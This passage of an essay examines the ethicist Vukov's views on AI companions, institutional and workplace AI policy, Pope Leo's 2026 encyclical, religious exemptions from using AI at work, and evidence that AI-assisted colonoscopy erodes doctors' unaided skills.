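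Vukov's excerpted chapter is about virtual reality, video games and theme parks. He does not mention AI companions there or in the interviews with the Catholic Herald and Crux, so his view of them can only be inferred. The natural inference starts with Steve, a person who has a body, has good and bad days, and could one day meet Vukov at a bonfire. If friendship with Steve falls short of friendship with Greg, friendship with a chatbot should fall further short, and what Vukov concedes about Xbox friends does not apply to chatbots.

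Nozick's point about wanting to be a certain kind of person also applies. An AI companion can recommend a novel and discuss the ending at any hour, but it never needs help, so its user receives support without having to be a good friend to anyone. Some philosophers go further and argue that people can't be friends with an AI, because friendship requires caring about the other's good for its own sake and an AI has no good of its own. Their argument would fail if a chatbot turned out to have interests, but Vukov's point about bodily company would still hold.

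Vukov's concessions suggest that he would not condemn everyone who uses an AI companion. One Replika user, most of whose relatives had died and whose friends had moved on, called the comfort it brought a blessing. He was not giving up time with friends to use it, unlike a teenager who stops seeing her classmates because a chatbot is easier company. When Vukov taught virtual reality in 2022, he had students consider what it offered people too ill for ordinary social life, and he could ask the same about AI companions.

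*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites reports that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. It also describes a sexually explicit character in xAI's Grok app, whose iOS version reportedly carried an age rating of 12 at the time. Vukov's remark about red lines concerned adults deciding whether to write their own notes, so it gives no reason to avoid firm rules on how companies treat children. His first premise, that each choice is innocent, also does not fit a company that offers such a product to a child.

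Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, says its companions can make people happier, according to AI Frontiers. Muldoon and Parke argue that such apps exploit loneliness. Short experiments partly support Kuyda. In one series, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In one study the relief recurred over a week, and feeling heard explained much of it. This is good evidence that the comfort is real, but a week is too short to show whether people begin to neglect their friends.

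Heavy use looks less benign in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 participants, using ChatGPT rather than a companion app. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialize less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

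The two sets of findings are compatible. Someone could feel better after every conversation with a chatbot and still see less of her friends by the end of the year. A questionnaire might show that she was less lonely, even though Vukov would think she had lost something. To test his argument, researchers would have to assign some people to use an AI companion for many months and others to go without one, then count how often each group met their friends.

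## Work and institutional policy, 2024 to 2026

By June 2026 Vukov was more worried about AI than he had been when *Staying Human* came out. He told Crux that two years earlier he had thought mostly about algorithms that steer what people buy and watch, and about AI-generated text, images and fake news. These still mattered to him, but he said the arrival of AI in the workforce and in warfare had made the subject "much more pressing".

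Personal restraint is less effective at limiting AI use in these settings. Anyone can choose to write a thank-you note by hand, but a claims handler may have no say in whether she uses the AI system her insurer has bought. Limits on AI at work therefore depend partly on employers, institutions and governments. Vukov doubts that governments have more power than the technology industry. He told Crux that the industry has power, influence and money that in some ways transcend nation states.

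### Churches, hospitals and businesses

In 2024 Vukov gave his firmest advice to an institution, telling The Tablet that his own Church should not use language models to produce documents, commentaries or homilies. He said the answer was "pretty clear". But in the same interview he said there were no red lines for people making everyday choices.

He gave no reason for the ban, but his account of the human person suggests one in the case of homilies. A priest preparing a sermon has to think about the reading and the people who will hear it, some of whom he may have visited in hospital that week, and even a better chatbot would not do this for him. The ban on "documents" is harder to defend because the word covers so much. Hardly anyone would think less of a parish for using software to draft a notice about its car park. A diocese that wanted to adopt Vukov's ban would first have to decide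 which documents it covers.

He has not proposed similar bans for other institutions. In his November 2025 lecture, reported by St. John's University, he said that in practice AI often promotes efficiency and profit instead of human dignity, and that values need to guide its use in medicine, education and business. Things go wrong, he said, "when our value alignment gets off". Vukov applies "alignment" to the institution using AI, whereas AI researchers usually use the word to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers intend. In his sense, a hospital is well aligned if it uses a tool for the good of its patients and staff and doesn't let efficiency override their dignity.

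John Slattery, a theologian in the same Vatican-linked research group as Vukov, spoke to Munch for the Catholic magazine Commonweal. As an example of where efficiency without such a limit could lead, he imagined an employer asking whether people "really need this much sleep". He also said that AI could relieve people of onerous work.

Efficiency and dignity are not always opposed, however. A hospital that schedules its scans with AI might see a frightened patient three weeks sooner. If four clerks lose their jobs to the same software, the dignity of both the patient and the clerks is at stake. Vukov would want the hospital to look beyond the savings, but that wouldn't settle whether to buy the software.

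### Putting the vulnerable first

Vukov also offers guidance through the "preferential option for the poor", a principle of Catholic social teaching that people making a decision should consider the needs of the poor and vulnerable first, though not only theirs. At St. John's he applied it to personal choices and especially to social and political ones. He granted that anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT for free, but said that AI tools are distributed unequally and often unjustly. He charged that society has adopted AI "without really giving an option at all to the vulnerable", let alone a preferential one.

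The charge uses "option" in two senses. In the Church's phrase, the option is other people's choice to put the poor first. Vukov adds that the poor have had no choice of their own, which is a separate complaint and calls for a different remedy. A poor school that cannot afford good tutoring software needs more access to AI, while a poor patient whose clinic offers her only a chatbot needs a way to refuse it and see a nurse.

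The charge is also sweeping, and the university's report of the lecture includes no example to support it. An institution can still act on the principle by finding out, before it buys a system, what would happen to the people least able to refuse it. At the imagined hospital, that would mean considering both the sickest patients and the low-paid clerks. Vukov does not explain how to choose between two vulnerable groups.

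### Babel and Jerusalem

Pope Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the rights and dignity of workers during the Industrial Revolution. Vukov told Link that the date was symbolic. The Vatican published the new encyclical on 25 May, and Vukov was one of several scholars who posted comments in The Pillar's *Live updates* (2026) as they read it.

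Vukov most valued Leo's contrast between two building projects in the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel want to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. Nehemiah leads people back from exile in Babylon to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem together. Vukov told Crux that the tower was in many ways a monument to its builders' egos, while the walls served the common good and the return of worship to the city. He concluded that building new technology is acceptable if people direct it towards the right ends. In The Pillar he agreed with Tim Hwang, a researcher at the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, that this contrast replaces the choice between accepting and rejecting AI. He expected it to be "foundational" for Catholic scholars and practitioners.

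The two projects also differ in how the builders treat people. Leo warns of a "Babel syndrome", in which people idolize profit, sacrifice the weak to it and pretend that data and performance can capture even the mystery of the person. Nehemiah, in a phrase Vukov picked out, "rebuilds relationships before rebuilding with stones". By this standard, a firm that judges its call-centre staff solely by software that counts their calls is building Babel, even if its queues get shorter. If it first asked the staff which calls they would gladly hand over, it would be closer to Nehemiah. According to the Hank Center's *In the News*, Vukov made a similar complaint on the podcast No Small Endeavor, arguing that modern culture had already reduced human beings to data processors and that AI exposes this.

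However, a company could be building Babel while sincerely believing that its product serves the common good. Vukov drew attention to a paragraph that makes the contrast depend less on good intentions. In it, Leo writes that ethical discernment must also examine how a system "is designed" and what vision of the person its data and models contain. Vukov called this "really important" because it means that people can't simply ask whether they are using AI for good or ill. By this reasoning, a school would be responsible for which AI systems it buys as well as how it uses them.

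Most schools and hospitals cannot inspect a model they rent from a large company. Even its developers understand it only in part, as Leo acknowledges. Steven Platt, who directs an AI lab at Loyola's business school, suggested to Link that AI could soon face rules similar to the long official review a drug company must complete before selling a new medicine. A hospital could then rely on the regulator's inspection, as it does with drugs.

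Leo's admission of ignorance also led to a disagreement in The Pillar. Charlie Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, asked how the Pope could be so sure in the next paragraph that AI's power "remains entirely tied to data processing". Vukov replied that the admission concerns what people know about AI, while the declaration concerns what AI is. When Camosy objected that the declaration was a technical claim, Vukov called this "a good point", but predicted that the claim would prove true "no matter how things turn out", given the Church's view of human intelligence. That makes the claim hard to test. If everything a computer does counts as data processing, the claim is true but leaves open what data processing can achieve.

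Vukov also noted Leo's description of the Church's social teaching as "a process of shared discernment" rather than a handbook of norms. In 2024 Vukov had recommended quiet personal acts of resistance, whereas shared discernment requires a community to deliberate together. Brian Boyd, another contributor to The Pillar, gave the example of Wyoming Catholic College, which is known for its low-tech policy. He praised the college for starting from the good it seeks, the leisure that a liberal education needs, and then choosing tools to serve it. Shared discernment can therefore produce a firm policy, though a policy that suits one college may not suit a hospital.

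Leo still thinks small acts matter. In a passage Link quotes, he writes that a civilization of love will arise from "the sum total of small and steadfast acts of fidelity".

### Advice about jobs

Twelve days before the encyclical came out, Vukov and Michael Murphy, the Hank Center's director, held a public dialogue in Hinsdale, Illinois, called *AI, The Future of Work, And Pope Leo's First Encyclical*. The host, the Lumen Christi Institute, described the topic as the Church's response to social media, "cyberreality" and artificial intelligence. The description gives no advice on which jobs to look for or what to do after losing one. In the June interview with Crux, Vukov named the workforce as a reason for concern but also didn't say how workers should respond.

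Vukov may go further in a book. The Hank Center's list of its leaders' writings includes *Reclaiming Reality*, forthcoming from Ignatius Press in autumn 2026. His October 2026 lecture at Baylor has the same title.

Other people connected with the research group have been more specific. Brian Patrick Green, who co-edited its second book, told Straus that people should expect their jobs to change and should keep up with technology to avoid setting themselves up to be replaced. Bishop Paul Tighe told Munch that people in Silicon Valley want some universal benefit to compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI. He replied that work also gives people identity, company and a way to express their creativity, so money would not make up for everything they lost. Tighe's view is close to Vukov's remark at Holy Cross about the dignity of being able to do a job. Green's advice is harder to combine with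 Vukov's, because a worker who keeps up with technology to stay employed may have to use AI for tasks she would rather do herself.

### When an employer expects AI use

Many workers now face some version of this conflict. In *As bosses push workers to use AI*, Osmonbekov (2026) cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which 52 per cent of US workers said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 21 per cent in 2023. The chief executive of Shopify, an e-commerce company, has called AI use a baseline expectation.

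On 25 September 2026 the University of Kentucky granted David Durman, a research administrator, a religious exemption from personally using AI. The press reported the exemption in October. Durman edits grant applications and works on compliance, and he has been a humanist for about 30 years. His case for refusing AI is based on humanism and differs from Vukov's. He told Osmonbekov that he had read parts of *Magnifica Humanitas* but that it had not necessarily influenced his request.

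One of Durman's reasons nevertheless resembles Vukov's. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Humanist Gets Religious Exemption from Using AI at Work* that Durman said thinking through his work and his dealings with other people helps him develop "as a moral person". He said that handing this thinking over to AI would undercut his ability to be a moral actor, whether or not it was taxing, and even if the software edited grant applications better than he does. Unlike Vukov, he concluded that he could not in good conscience use generative AI at all.

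Durman relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires US employers to reasonably accommodate employees' religious practice unless this causes undue hardship. Mollman (2026), in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*, explains that the law also covers sincere moral beliefs outside organized religion. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, employers who refuse an accommodation have had to show that it would impose substantial costs on their business. Durman wrote to the university in late August, and the process took about a month. He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it, and submit material through websites that run on it.

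The case was easy for the university because it had encouraged staff to use AI but had not required it. Durman applied in case a requirement came later. The case of Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, is somewhat harder. She obtained a similar exemption from a technology company in May 2026 and, according to Futurism, now writes and reviews her code by hand. Neither exemption is sure to last. Kentucky's spokesman said that the university may review such arrangements as technology and jobs change. If AI made everyone else in an office several times as productive, an employer could more easily show that an exemption was costly.

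The law is also a poor fit for someone who follows Vukov. A Catholic administrator in Durman's office might be happy to have AI check a budget but want to write to anxious applicants herself. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, distinguishes sincere religious beliefs from personal preferences, and her objection could look like a preference. Neither Vukov's words nor the Pope's would help her much. Vukov draws no red lines, and Michael Naughton, who directs a centre for Catholic studies at the University of St. Thomas, said that anyone who reads Leo's remarks as a right to refuse AI at work is "probably going down the wrong alley". Durman's blanket objection is easier to present to an employer than the administrator's case-by-case judgement.

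An employee can still limit her use of AI where her employer lets her choose how to work. She can draft a difficult letter before opening the software, or ask a colleague in person. Where she doesn't have that choice, she needs the support of other people. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios cannot require a writer to use AI. It protects writers of any religion and lets them use AI if the studio agrees. Vukov has not proposed such agreements in his interviews with The Tablet and Crux, but they would give employees the choice his advice depends on.

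### Skills lost and gained

Researchers can test, at least for technical skills, Durman's fear that people lose abilities when they hand over their work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can highlight possible adenomas (growths that may turn into cancer) on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of doctors in Poland who worked without this help after becoming used to it.

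The study covered more than 1,400 colonoscopies by experienced doctors, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025). The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and several months after AI use became routine. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the earlier period and 22.4 per cent in the later one, a fall of six percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

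The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI beforehand, so something else that changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload, may explain part of the fall. Differences in the patients' age and sex do not seem to explain it, because the link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

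Doctors find more adenomas during colonoscopies while using AI. In a trial at several hospitals, AI raised the detection rate by 12.5 per cent overall, and by 16.3 per cent among people who had come for screening, without leading doctors to remove more harmless tissue (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*). A British trial, COLO-DETECT, also found that doctors detected more adenomas per procedure with AI (reported in The Hospitalist, 2025).

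The software can help doctors find growths while weakening their ability to find them without it, which makes a hospital's decision harder than a choice about a thank-you note. A doctor who turned the software off to preserve her skills would probably miss growths that it would have caught, and her patient would be harmed. A doctor who always leaves it on may do worse when it fails, or when she moves to a clinic that can't afford it. At that clinic, her loss of skill would harm poorer patients, whom Vukov wants institutions to consider first.

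A hospital could have its doctors practise on recorded procedures, where missing an adenoma harms nobody, or schedule some sessions without AI and accept that the doctors may find fewer adenomas. Vukov's principles are grounds for caring about both the patients and the doctors' skill, but they do not specify how many such sessions to schedule, how large a drop in unaided detection to tolerate, or whether a doctor may refuse the software.
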